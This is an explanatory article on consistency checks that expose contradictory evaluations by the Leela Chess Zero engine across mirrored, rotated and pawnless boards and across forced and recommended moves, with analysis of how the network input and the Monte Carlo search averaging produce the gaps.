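# Self-contradictions in Leela Chess Zero's evaluations: mirrored boards, forced moves and its own recommended moves

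## How Leela evaluates a position and how it can be tested without knowing the answer

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free, open-source chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2018. It plays far better than any human. Like other engines, it gives each position it examines an evaluation, a number that expresses how good the position is for the player to move. Chess players use these evaluations to see who is winning a game or where a grandmaster went wrong, but they mostly have to trust them because nobody plays well enough to check them.

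Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), three computer scientists at ETH Zurich, found a way to detect some of Leela's wrong evaluations without knowing the correct ones. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they gave Leela pairs of positions whose true values must match under the rules of chess, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped, or a position before and after a player's only legal move. Leela's two evaluations were usually close, but in a small share of pairs they were far apart, so at least one had to be wrong. How much such a disagreement matters depends on how Leela produced the evaluations.

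### The network

Leela Chess Zero's *What is Lc0?* divides Leela into two parts, the engine and the net. The engine is an ordinary program that keeps track of the board and makes the moves. The net is a neural network that supplies the chess judgement. It is stored in a separate file, and users can run the same engine with different networks. The design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela's networks have since become stronger than AlphaZero.

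The network receives a position as a stack of 112 grids, each 8×8. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, twelve of these grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each type and colour of piece. Others give the same information for the previous seven half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), and the rest hold information such as castling rights. The network computes two main outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each legal move. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 release v0.29.0* (2022) describes this as the probability that the move is the best one available. Leela Chess Zero's description of the network specifies that the policy covers 1,858 conceivable moves. The engine masks out those that are illegal in the current position.

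The other output, the value, consists of three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, which add up to 1. AlphaZero used a single number instead, as did Leela's networks until July 2019. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the networks changed because a single number has to treat a draw as half a win, so it cannot distinguish a quiet position from a wild one in which either side may win. Two drawn games from one championship match between engines show the difference. In one, Leela kept the probability of a draw below one half until about move 50, with real winning chances for both sides, while the rival engine Stockfish had displayed 0.0 since move 22. In the other, Leela rated a draw as almost certain from early on.

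### The search

One pass through the network already yields an evaluation, though a rough one. Leela refines it with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the position on the board and branches with every legal move, then with every reply, and so on. A position examined in this tree is a node, and the number of nodes allowed is the search budget. (The "Monte Carlo" in the name is a leftover. Older programs played random games to the end from each new position, where AlphaZero and Leela run the network instead.)

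Each round of the search starts at the top of the tree and follows moves downward until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step down it takes the move with the highest score on this rule, which Leela's developers call PUCT:

score = q + c × prior × √(visits to the parent position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here q is the average of the values found so far beneath the move, on a scale where -1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. The prior is the policy's probability for the move, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for a move that has a high prior and that the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits.

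To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a position has 100 visits and c is 2. One move has a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. Another has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.20, so its score is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. The search tries the second move next, even though its average is lower. If that average stays at 0.20, the second move's score falls below the first move's after three more visits.

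A move with no visits has no average yet. AlphaZero assigns it 0, the value of a draw. Leela starts from the parent position's value and subtracts a penalty that grows with the share of the policy's probability already explored, on the assumption that moves the search leaves until late are probably worse.

The network estimates the value of the new position and assigns priors to the moves available there. If the game has ended, for example by checkmate, the actual result replaces the network's estimate. The search then works back up the path, adding one to each position's visit count and including the new value in its average. The value's sign is reversed at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When the budget runs out, Leela picks the move with the most visits, which is usually, but not always, the move with the highest q.

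An evaluation is therefore an average over many lines of play, which can make it wrong. Suppose a move loses by force to a single reply, and the policy gives that reply a tiny prior. After 100 visits beneath the move, 95 may have gone to harmless lines worth 0.5 and only 5 to the refutation, worth -1. The average is then 0.425, a comfortable edge, for a move whose true value is -1. More visits would correct this, because the refutation now scores very well for the opponent and the search will concentrate on it. But a small budget may run out before that happens, or before the search tries the reply at all. The Leela Chess Zero wiki lists missing fairly shallow tactics as a known weakness, relative to the engine's play otherwise.

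Fluri and colleagues used the q of a position's best move as its evaluation, rather than the average over the entire tree, because visits to moves Leela ends up rejecting lower that average. The best move's q is closer to what an engine's user wants to know, which is how the game should turn out if the player makes the right move. This q is still an average over the opponent's replies and everything after them.

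### From q to a chance of winning

A q of 0.56 means little to most readers, so for their example positions Fluri and colleagues converted it into a win probability. The conversion needs one more number, d, Leela's estimate of the probability of a draw. Write w for the probability of a win and l for that of a loss. Two facts connect them. Since a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, the expected result is

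w - l = q

and since the game must end in one of three ways,

w + d + l = 1.

Adding the two equations removes l and leaves 2w + d = q + 1, so

w = (q + 1 - d) / 2.

If Leela gives a position a 0.68 chance of a win, 0.20 of a draw and 0.12 of a loss, then q = 0.68 - 0.12 = 0.56. The formula returns (0.56 + 1 - 0.20) / 2 = 0.68, which matches the win probability. The developers' sample of Leela's output, in thousandths, shows 395 for a win, 324 for a draw and 281 for a loss. That gives a q of 0.114, and the formula again returns the win probability, 0.395.

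Fluri and colleagues counted contradictions by the difference in q, which can be as large as 2, but illustrated them with win probabilities, which can differ by at most 1. A gap of 0.5 in q corresponds to 25 percentage points of win probability if the chance of a draw stays the same, and to 50 points if the chance of a loss stays the same. Comparing q alone would also miss some contradictions, because q is 0 both for a certain draw and for an even chance of winning or losing with no chance of a draw.

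Leela always scores a position for the player to move. Suppose White is to move and the evaluation is 0.56. After White moves, it is Black's turn, and if the assessment of the game is unchanged, the evaluation must be -0.56, because Black's chance of winning is White's chance of losing. The formula gives that chance as (-0.56 + 1 - 0.20) / 2 = 0.12. A check that compares a position before and after a move therefore tests whether the two evaluations are exact negatives of each other, and measures a contradiction by how far their sum is from zero. Evaluations of 0.56 both before and after the move contradict each other by 1.12, because the first means that White is winning and the second means that Black is.

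A position and its mirror image should have equal evaluations without any such correction. Mirroring swaps the colours of the pieces and also which colour is to move, so the player to move has the same prospects on both boards. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change whose turn it is, and the evaluations should be equal there too.

### Catching errors without an answer key

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Computers have worked out all of these results only for endings with a handful of pieces. For other positions, a crude substitute for knowing the correct result is to let engines play whole games and count the results. This measures an engine's overall strength but gives hardly any information about which of its individual evaluations are wrong, since a player can misjudge a position badly and still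 win the game.

Fluri and colleagues got round the missing answers with a rule in two parts, P and Q. P is a condition on a set of inputs, and Q is a condition on the corresponding outputs. A human must be able to check both, and they must fit together in such a way that whenever the inputs satisfy P, their true values satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with the rule if its outputs behave as the true values do:

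P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) for all inputs.

For mirrored boards, P is the statement that one position is the colour-swapped mirror image of the other, and Q is the statement that the two positions have equal values. If P holds but Leela's evaluations violate Q, at least one evaluation must be wrong, because the true values satisfy Q. We can conclude this without knowing the true values, but we can't tell from it which evaluation is wrong, or whether both are.

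The size of the disagreement also sets a minimum for the error. If two evaluations that should be equal differ by 0.6, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more, whatever the true value is.

Under perfect play, the true value of a position is -1, 0 or 1, so an evaluation of 0.56 is strictly wrong even if it contradicts no other evaluation. Such a fraction makes sense only as a statement of uncertainty, meaning that the player to move will probably win but might not. Even then, a contradiction counts against the engine, because a position and its mirror image pose the same problem and nothing about the game could justify more confidence on one board than on the other. The disagreement has to come from the network or the search.

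A single pair that breaks a rule proves the model is inconsistent, but for most rules it is very hard to prove that no such pair exists. Fluri and colleagues say they prefer soundness to completeness. They mostly chose rules that hold without exception, so that each violation is a real error, and accepted that they would miss many errors. The check on Leela's recommended move is looser. An evaluation may change slightly as a game nears its end, so they ignored such small discrepancies.

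Passing the checks is weak evidence that an engine evaluates positions well. A program that returned 0 for every position would pass them all and be useless for chess. An engine can also misjudge a position and its mirror image by the same amount, and comparing the two will not reveal the error. The rate of violations is therefore a lower limit on how often Leela errs, and the true error rate may be much higher.

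For decades, software testers have checked programs whose correct outputs they don't know. Testers usually compare a program's output with the correct one, which requires a source of correct outputs, called an "oracle". *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the observation that many programs have no practical oracle. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a road network. On a large network, a tester can't confirm by hand that a route of length 34 is the shortest, but can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the roads run both ways, the answer must again be 34. The tester can also pick a point along the reported route and ask for the shortest distances from the start to that point and from that point to the destination, which must add up to 34.

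Chen and colleagues also noted that metamorphic testing uses each test a program appears to pass to create new ones, designed around the mistakes such a program is likely to contain. Testers tend to set these passed tests aside as uninformative. Their rule about the roads fails if there are one-way streets, and a tester who overlooked that would report faults in a program that had none. Chess has similar restrictions, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook began. Turning the board round is therefore a valid test only in positions with no pawns and no castling rights.

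Fluri and colleagues present their checks as an instance of this method. Earlier work with machine-learning models typically dealt with cases where the right answer was hard to obtain, and they extend the method to cases where it is beyond human knowledge. They used chess mainly to study how people could supervise AI systems whose decisions no human can grade, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Most proposals in that field have humans and capable models work together to reach answers that deserve confidence, whereas Fluri and colleagues looked for answers that a human can confidently reject. Chess suited them because it was one of the few activities in which machines had already surpassed people, and because its symmetries are simple enough for an amateur to verify. They ran the same checks on Stockfish and similar ones on language models that forecast events or judge legal cases.

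### The common set-up

A model with some randomness can give different answers to the same input. If Leela's evaluations had varied from run to run, a gap between two mirrored boards might have been noise. Leela's normal mode does introduce such variation. Graphics processors are efficient only when they handle many positions at once, so the engine collects a batch of positions before it has the results for any of them, and which positions are in the batch affects where the search goes next.

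Fluri and colleagues ran Leela on a single thread with a batch size of one, and disabled the options that let it fetch positions in advance or process them out of order. They also turned off a shortcut that ends a search early once no other move can catch up with the leading one. These settings make the engine slower but not weaker for a given number of nodes. The graphics processor's arithmetic still introduces slight randomness, which they say is too small to affect the results meaningfully.

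The measurements used release 0.29 of the engine, from the end of 2022, and the network labelled T807785. The network came from training run T80, as its number indicates. That run began in April 2022 and used a network of 15 residual blocks with 512 filters each, a larger relative of the type AlphaZero had used. The network was recent but probably not the best at the time, since Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) names BT2, an early transformer network, as the strongest in existence in January 2023. The measurements therefore describe a design that Leela's developers have since replaced with transformers.

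By default each evaluation used 400 nodes, which Fluri and colleagues regarded as a good compromise between speed and superhuman play.

Three of the four checks drew on real games. For mirrored positions, forced moves and recommended moves alike, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of games between strong players. They wanted middlegames, because people have studied openings and endgames heavily and solved parts of them. Since there is no agreed definition of a middlegame, they combined several. A position qualified if it met all of these conditions:

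- it occurred after move 15;
- it contained at least 10 pieces;
- more than 5 of those were neither pawns nor kings;
- it contained a queen, or else more than 6 pieces other than pawns and kings.

The last condition matters only when exactly six such pieces are left, and then one of them must be a queen. Together, the conditions keep the board fairly full, so the positions are well away from the endings that computers have solved.

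The fourth check, on rotated and reflected boards, needs positions without pawns. Such positions are rare in master games with this many pieces on the board, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random.

The Leela experiments ran on a cluster of eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. They took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single card, or a little over nine days with all eight running.

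## Mirrored, colour-flipped and rotated boards

White and Black differ only in who moves first and which end of the board they start from. Two of the four checks use this symmetry. Position mirroring swaps the colours and works for any position. Board transformations rotate or reflect the board and work only when there are no pawns and no castling rights.

### Swapping the colours

In the mirror image of a position, every piece has the opposite colour and stands on the same file but the opposite rank. A white knight on f3 becomes a black knight on f6. If it was White's turn, it is now Black's.

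Fluri and colleagues keep the rest of the game state, such as castling rights, fixed. For the check to be valid, these rights must switch colours along with the pieces. If White could still castle kingside in the original, Black must be able to do so in the mirror image. The same applies to en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just passed it with a double step. If White has just moved a pawn from e2 to e4, next to a black pawn on d4, Black may capture it by moving to e3. In the mirror image, Black has just moved a pawn from e7 to e5, next to a white pawn on d5, and White may capture it by moving to e6. Without that right, the mirrored position has one fewer legal move and could have a different value. The count of moves since the last capture or pawn move must also stay the same, because it can lead to a draw.

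Once all this matches, every legal move in the original has exactly one counterpart in the mirror image, and the two resulting positions are again mirror images. The true value v of a position depends only on the positions that can follow it:

v(position) = the largest value of -v(next position) over all legal moves

When the game is over, the two boards have the same result, because a checkmated White king becomes a checkmated Black king and the player to move has lost on both. Positions one move from the end must therefore have the same values as their mirror images, as must positions two moves from the end, and so on back to any position in a game.

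A half-turn of the board couldn't replace the flip. With the colours swapped, the pawns would still advance towards the enemy, but the king would be on the wrong side of the queen. Black's king on e8 would become a white king on d1, and White can't castle from there.

### Turning a board without pawns

Fluri and colleagues used all seven ways to rotate or reflect a square board onto itself, not counting the one that leaves it unchanged. The table lists them and shows where each moves a piece on b1.

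| Transformation | A piece on b1 goes to |
|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° clockwise | a7 |
| Rotation by 180° | g8 |
| Rotation by 270° clockwise | h2 |
| Reflection top to bottom | b8 |
| Reflection left to right | g1 |
| Reflection over the diagonal from a1 to h8 | a2 |
| Reflection over the diagonal from a8 to h1 | h7 |

Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights have no preferred direction. A rook moves along ranks and files, and a quarter-turn only exchanges the two. A knight has the same eight jumps however the board is turned. Some of the transformations exchange light and dark squares, so a dark-squared bishop becomes a light-squared one. But this happens to every bishop, so bishops that moved on the same colour of square still do. The argument for mirrored positions therefore applies here too, and all eight boards have the same value.

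Pawns break this symmetry. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a7, Black has only a king on e5, and it is White's turn. White promotes the pawn to a queen on the next move and wins. The seven transformations have different effects on this position:

- The reflection from left to right puts the pawn on h7, where it still promotes at once. White still wins.
- The half-turn puts the pawn on h2 and the Black king on d4. The pawn now needs five moves to promote, the Black king reaches it in time, and the game is a draw.
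- The reflection from top to bottom puts the pawn on a2 and the Black king on e4, which is a draw for the same reason.
- The two quarter-turns and the two diagonal reflections put the pawn on the first or last rank, where no pawn can ever stand.

An engine that gave all these boards the same evaluation would be wrong. Position mirroring works in this example because it swaps the colours as well as flipping the board. The pawn becomes a black pawn on a2 with Black to move, so Black promotes and wins.

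Castling causes a similar problem even without pawns. A king on e1 and a rook on h1 may be able to castle, but a left-to-right reflection puts them on d1 and a1, where they can't.

The example also shows that the left-to-right reflection works on any position without castling rights, since it doesn't change the direction pawns move. It could have been used to check ordinary positions from games in which both players had already castled, but Fluri and colleagues used it only together with the other six transformations, on boards without pawns.

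### The random boards and the largest gap

Each of the 200,000 random boards has eight pieces. Both sides have the same four, none of them pawns, such as a king, a queen, a rook and a knight. Material is equal, so an engine can't evaluate the position by counting pieces. The result depends on where the pieces stand and whose move it is. Pieces scattered over an open board will often attack one another from the start, so a single capture or check may be decisive.

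Leela evaluated each board and its seven transformed versions with the usual 400 nodes. The measure of inconsistency was the largest difference:

gap = the largest value of |q(board) - q(transformed board)| over the seven transformations

The largest of seven differences will exceed a threshold more often than a single difference would. Suppose Leela evaluates seven of the eight boards at 0.10 and the eighth at 0.30. The gap is 0.20, so that one board is enough to make the position count as a violation at a threshold of 0.1. The other three checks compare just one pair per position, so each position has only one chance to exceed the threshold.

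If r is the average failure rate of the seven transformations, the share of boards on which at least one fails is between r and 7r. If that share is 20%, r is between about 3% and 20%. It would be close to 3% if the seven failures rarely occurred on the same board. Some overlap is likely because all seven comparisons use the evaluation of the original board, and an error there can push several gaps over the threshold together.

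### How often the evaluations disagreed

The table gives the share of positions in which the gap in q exceeded each threshold. The columns are cumulative, so a gap of 0.6 counts in the first four.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

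On about 40,000 of the random boards, some rotation or reflection changed the evaluation by more than 0.05. Only about 1,200 of these boards had a gap above 0.25, about 180 had one above 0.5, and fewer than 20 had one above 1.0. The gaps above 1.0 are the plainest contradictions. Two evaluations with the same sign can't differ by more than 1, so on these boards Leela rated the player to move as better off than the opponent in one orientation and worse off in another.

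Mirrored positions gave far fewer violations. Leela's two evaluations were within 0.05 of each other in 99.6% of the pairs. Around 280 of the 400,000 positions had a gap above 0.1 and around 40 had one above 0.25. The largest gap was between 0.75 and 1.0, roughly the difference between an even game and one that is nearly won.

At the first three thresholds, the rate for board transformations is between 50 and 90 times the rate for mirroring. Taking the maximum of seven comparisons can't account for all of this difference, because it can inflate the rates at most sevenfold. Dividing the transformation rates by seven gives 2.9%, 0.9% and 0.09%, which are still about 7, 12 and 9 times the mirroring rates.

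The published examples are much more extreme than the typical violation. In the October 2023 version of the paper, the differences in win probability reach 69 percentage points. The June version describes an example in which rotating the board raised White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%. If White's chance of winning is 0.71, its chance of losing is at most 0.29, so q from White's side is at least 0.42. If White's chance of winning is 0.01, q is at most 0.01. The two evaluations therefore differ by at least 0.41 in q, and only a small fraction of the random boards had a gap that large.

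The failures on mirrored boards are rarer, but Fluri and colleagues point out in their summary that these occurred in positions strong players had reached in real games. An artificial arrangement of pieces therefore cannot explain them.

### Why Leela nearly always passes the mirroring test

The explanation is largely that Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds on Leela's networks to imitate human play, describes the player to move as always playing from the bottom of the board. Balaz (2020) asked about this in *Input planes for neural network*, a thread on Leela's forum, and one reply was that the networks always train from White's perspective and that "things are switched" when it is Black's turn.

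The software library lczerolens rebuilds Leela's input. Its code makes one grid for each of the six piece types, first for the player to move and then for the opponent. If Black is to move, it flips all twelve grids top to bottom.

Position mirroring performs these same operations. If White is to move and has a knight on f3, the network receives a grid for "own knights" with a mark on f3. In the mirrored position, Black is to move and has a knight on f6. The engine flips the board, so the knight is again marked on f3 in the "own knights" grid. The same happens to every other piece, so the network receives identical piece grids for both positions.

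The input still contains the colour of the side to move. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes Leela's classic format, in which the grids are numbered from 0 to 111. Grid 108 contains all ones if it is Black's turn and all zeros if it is White's. UniMaia describes the same grid, and the lczerolens code fills it the same way. Of the 112 grids, it may be the only one that differs between a position and its mirror image, provided the engine fills the grids for the seven earlier positions identically on both boards.

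Sources disagree about what the four grids for castling rights hold. Klein and UniMaia label them by colour, two for White and two for Black, but in the lczerolens code they hold the rights of the player to move and then those of the opponent. If the colour labels were literally correct, mirroring a position with castling rights could change these grids too. The lczerolens version fits better with the Chessprogramming wiki, which calls the engine's own record of the board "color agnostic", with own and opposing pieces and a flag for whether the board is flipped. The question probably affects few of the 400,000 positions, since all come from after move 15, when most players have castled or lost the right to.

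Fluri and colleagues give the number of the network they tested but not its input format. Leela Chess Zero's *C++ interface* explains that each network's file determines what its 112 grids contain. The tested network probably used the classic format. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave, in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, used that format to train networks on games from T80, the tested network's training run. The results on rotated boards also count against the main alternative, a format introduced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) that converts equivalent boards to one standard orientation. With that format, rotating a board without pawns would have barely changed the evaluation.

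The network's design suggests how the colour grid could lead to different evaluations, though this is an inference. According to Leela Chess Zero's description of the network, its filters are 3×3, so each computes a weighted sum over a square and its neighbours. Changing the colour grid from all zeros to all ones therefore shifts a filter's output by the same amount on every square except those at the edge of the board. If training had made all these shifts zero, the network would ignore colour, but the violations suggest that training didn't quite do this.

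It is less clear why the network learned to use the colour at all. Perhaps White, who moves first, scores better in the training games, and the network learned a slight preference for White that it applies even to positions where the first move no longer matters.

A small difference in the network's output can grow during the search. If two moves have almost the same score and the colour grid changes which is higher, the search visits a different move first on the mirrored board. It will usually visit the other move soon afterwards, and the averages will end up close together. But if the budget runs out when the search has just found a strong reply on one board and is about to find it on the other, the evaluations can be far apart. This would explain why nearly all mirrored pairs agree closely and a handful differ by more than 0.5. The graphics processor's slight randomness could occasionally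 start the same process.

Passing the mirroring test is only weak evidence that Leela understands chess, because the engine converts the two boards to nearly the same input before the network evaluates them. By contrast, Stockfish with its neural network had a gap above 0.05 in 25.0% of mirrored pairs, though its evaluations aren't on a directly comparable scale.

AlphaZero would probably have failed this test more often than Leela did, because its input orients the board differently. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the board as flipped both horizontally and vertically when Black is to move, which is a half-turn. A black king on e8 then appears on d1, while Leela's flip puts it on e1. AlphaZero's network would therefore receive a position and its mirror image as left-to-right reflections of each other, and would have had to learn from its games that the two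 are equivalent.

### Why rotated boards are harder

Leela's input format makes no such adjustment for rotations, because the colours and the player to move stay the same. The network therefore receives the pieces on different squares. A half-turn moves a king from b1, in the corner nearest its own side, to g8, at the far end of the board.

Moving eight pieces changes at most 16 numbers in the grids for the current position, fewer than the 64 that change in the colour grid, but the network can't ignore where the pieces are. It can learn to ignore the colour grid, which encodes a single fact that has no bearing on the value of the position. A 3×3 filter has separate weights for the square above and the square below, so it may detect a pattern in one orientation and miss it in another. Near the end of the network, a layer that feeds the value output has separate weights for every square of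 the board. Nothing in this design ensures that a rotated board gets the same evaluation.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, dealt with this problem. Because the rules of Go are unaffected by rotation and reflection, AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. During the search, it also rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation, so that errors tied to one orientation would tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues dropped both methods for AlphaZero because the rules of chess are not symmetric in general.

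Leela follows AlphaZero's design, so its network presumably had to learn from ordinary games how much the board's orientation matters. Most positions in those games have pawns, which make orientation matter a great deal. A network that treats its own side of the board differently from the opponent's will therefore be right nearly all the time. It would have to stop doing so once the last pawn is gone, but its training games probably included few pawnless positions with eight pieces still on the board.

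The difference in input is therefore a plausible reason for the much higher rate of violations on rotated boards, but the two sets of results can't show how much of the increase it explains. Leela may be less reliable on random boards with many loose pieces than on positions from master games, whichever test is used.

Mirroring the 200,000 random boards would help to separate these causes. Fluri and colleagues' code would allow this, since *rl testing experiments* lists mirroring as an option of the program that runs the seven transformations. If Leela's evaluations of each board and its mirror image nearly always agreed, the random positions alone could not explain the 20.2%, and most of it would have to come from the change of orientation and the seven comparisons. A converse experiment could use positions from master games in which neither side can castle, and reflect them from left to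 right. This would test how well the network handles a change of orientation on the kind of board most like those it was trained on.

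## Evaluations before and after a forced move or Leela's own best move

Two other checks compare Leela's evaluations before and after a single move, rather than across mirrored or rotated versions of one position. Fluri and colleagues play the only legal move in the forced-move check and the move Leela rates best in the recommended-move check.

### One legal move

Suppose White's king stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, White's only other piece is a bishop on d3, and a black rook gives check from e1. The king has no safe square and White can't capture the rook, so the only legal move is to block the check by moving the bishop to f1.

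White may be winning or losing here, but the next move can't change that, because White has no choice about it. The formula behind the mirroring check gives the same answer. It takes the largest value of -v(next position) over all legal moves, and with one legal move there is only one number to choose from, so

v(before) = -v(after).

Leela's two evaluations should therefore add up to zero, and the gap is |q(before) + q(after)|.

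This rule doesn't depend on perfect play. Suppose both players are fallible and choose each move with some probability p. The expected result u of a position is then a weighted average:

u(position) = the sum of p(move) × -u(next position) over all legal moves

A player with one legal move makes it with probability 1, so again u(before) = -u(after). This rule holds whether we read Leela's number as a judgment of the position or as a forecast of a game between imperfect players.

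### The best of several moves

When there are several legal moves, an optimal move is one that attains the largest value in the formula, so v(before) = -v(after) holds for it too. Any other move leaves the player with less than the position was worth, and no move can leave the player with more. For example, if a position is a draw and 4 of its 30 legal moves keep the draw, any of those 4 leaves the value at 0, and the other 26 lose.

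Leela's recommended move may be one of the 26, but a bad move would not explain a sudden drop between the two evaluations. Fluri and colleagues used the q of the recommended move as the first evaluation, and this q is already Leela's evaluation of the position after that move. The second is its evaluation of the same position from the other side of the board. If the two are far apart, at least one is wrong.

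The check is still looser than the one for forced moves, because the uncertainty in an evaluation such as 0.56 shrinks as the game goes on, until the evaluation becomes 1, 0 or -1 at the end. Fluri and colleagues allow for a legitimate change of order 1/N from one move to the next. Spreading the total change over the N remaining half-moves gives a figure of this order. If an evaluation climbs steadily from 0.56 to 1 over 40 half-moves, it changes by 0.44 / 40 = 0.011 per half-move, which is well below the lowest threshold of 0.05.

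Real games are less even than that. After a sacrifice, the result may stay open for ten moves and then be settled in two. But Leela chooses the recommended move itself, so playing it adds no information that the first search didn't already take into account. If the evaluation jumps, it is usually because the second search found something the first one didn't. A jump of 0.5 may be a reasonable correction, but it still means that the first evaluation was badly off.

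A second reason for leniency is that the expected result of a game between fallible players can change without any error in evaluation. Suppose a player finds a move worth 0.40 with probability 0.7 and otherwise plays one worth 0.10. The expected result is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.31, and it rises by 0.09 to 0.40 once the player has found the better move. Leela's network learns to predict the results of games it plays against itself, so its value output is closer to this kind of forecast than to an evaluation that assumes perfect play. Fluri and colleagues removed this shift for the player about to move by using the q of the best move. A similar shift remains for the opponent, and it also affects forced moves.

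### How often the evaluations disagreed

The table gives the share of pairs in which the gap exceeded each threshold.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |

About 78,000 recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.05, compared with about 25,000 forced moves. The change was at most 0.1 for 87% of these recommended moves and 94% of these forced moves. It exceeded 0.5 for about 120 recommended moves and 40 forced ones.

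At the lowest threshold, random boards failed 20.2% of the time under rotation and reflection, and recommended moves failed about as often. At a threshold of 0.1, recommended moves failed less than half as often as the random boards, 2.6% against 6.1%. The recommended-move failures therefore cluster just above the lowest threshold, as we would expect if a small, regular effect produces most of them.

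Mirrored positions are a more informative comparison for forced moves, because both checks follow exactly from the rules of chess and both used positions from master games. The gap was above 0.05 for 6.3% of forced moves but only 0.4% of mirrored pairs. This is partly because the network receives almost the same input for both mirrored boards, and partly for arithmetic reasons.

### An average before the move, the best reply after it

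The calculation below is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's definition of an evaluation. It concerns how Leela combines the values it finds.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) gives the averaging rule for a basic form of Monte Carlo tree search. When a line of play through a move returns the value R, the move's average Q becomes Q + (R - Q)/n, where n is the number of visits to the move. Every visit therefore counts equally in the average, including visits to replies that the opponent would never choose.

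Take a position with one legal move and a budget of 400 nodes. One node is the position itself, and the other 399 visits all go through the forced move. Suppose that 300 of them go to a reply worth 0.30 to the opponent. Nearly all the rest go to other replies, which are worth 0.05 on average. (One visit is the network's initial look at the position after the forced move. Treating it as one of the others changes the result by less than 0.003.) The average over all 399 visits, from the opponent's side, is

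(300 × 0.30 + 99 × 0.05) / 399 = 0.24.

So Leela's evaluation before the forced move is -0.24 for the player who must make it.

Suppose the move has now been played, and the second search, with the opponent to move, builds exactly the same tree, with the same visits and values. The evaluation is now the q of the best reply, which is 0.30. The sum of the two evaluations is 0.30 - 0.24 = 0.06, so the pair counts as a violation at the 0.05 threshold. The sum isn't zero because the first evaluation averages all the replies searched, while the second uses only the best one.

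In general, if the tree stays the same,

gap = share of visits to other replies × (q of the best reply - average q of the others).

In the example, this is about 0.25 × 0.25. The gap is close to zero when the opponent has one obvious reply that gets almost all the visits, or when the alternatives are about equally good. Since 93.7% of forced moves had a gap of 0.05 or less, one of these conditions probably holds in most positions. A forced answer to a check often leaves the attacker with one clear continuation.

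The same calculation explains why this effect is very small for mirrored boards. Both evaluations are the q of a best move at the root of its own search tree, so both average over the opponent's replies in the same way and the distortion cancels out.

Averaging alone will rarely produce a large gap. For a gap of 0.5, for example, half the visits would have to go to replies a full point worse than the best one, and the search normally moves away from bad replies long before that. A large gap can occur when the search discovers a strong reply late. Suppose the first 250 visits go to replies worth 0 to the opponent, and the search then finds a winning reply, worth 1, and spends the other 149 visits on it. The average is 149 / 399 = 0.37. If the second evaluation is the q of the winning reply, the gap is 0.63. Ramanujan and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that averaging can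 make a search use a lot of computation to recover from poor early choices.

If averaging is the main cause of the small gaps, they should nearly always have the same sign. The evaluation before the move includes replies that are worse than the opponent's best, so it is too favourable to the player who makes the move, and the two evaluations should add up to slightly more than zero. From White's side, the evaluation would rise slightly when it is White's turn and fall slightly when it is Black's. The published table gives only absolute differences, but Fluri and colleagues released the scores for every position, so anyone could count the signs.

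The many small violations are therefore weaker evidence about Leela's judgement than they might seem. If Fluri and colleagues had used the average over all replies after the move, an identical tree would have given a gap of zero, but that average also includes moves that Leela later rejects. Gaps above 0.25 are harder to explain by averaging over a stable tree, so they are better evidence of real misjudgements.

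### What a choice of moves adds

The forced-move check can serve as a control for the recommended-move check. Both compare an average over replies with the q of the best reply, so both are subject to the effect just described. The recommended-move check has two further complications, which arise because there is a choice of moves.

The first search has to divide its budget. If Leela has 30 legal moves to consider, the recommended one may receive 240 of the 400 visits. After the move, all 400 nodes go to the position it leads to. The second search therefore examines that position with two-thirds more visits than the first, starts one half-move later and usually sees further along the critical lines. With a forced move, the two searches are nearly the same size, because all 399 visits in the first one already lie beneath the only move. (This holds only because Fluri and colleagues disabled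 the early-stopping shortcut. With no other move to catch up, it would presumably have ended the first search at once.)

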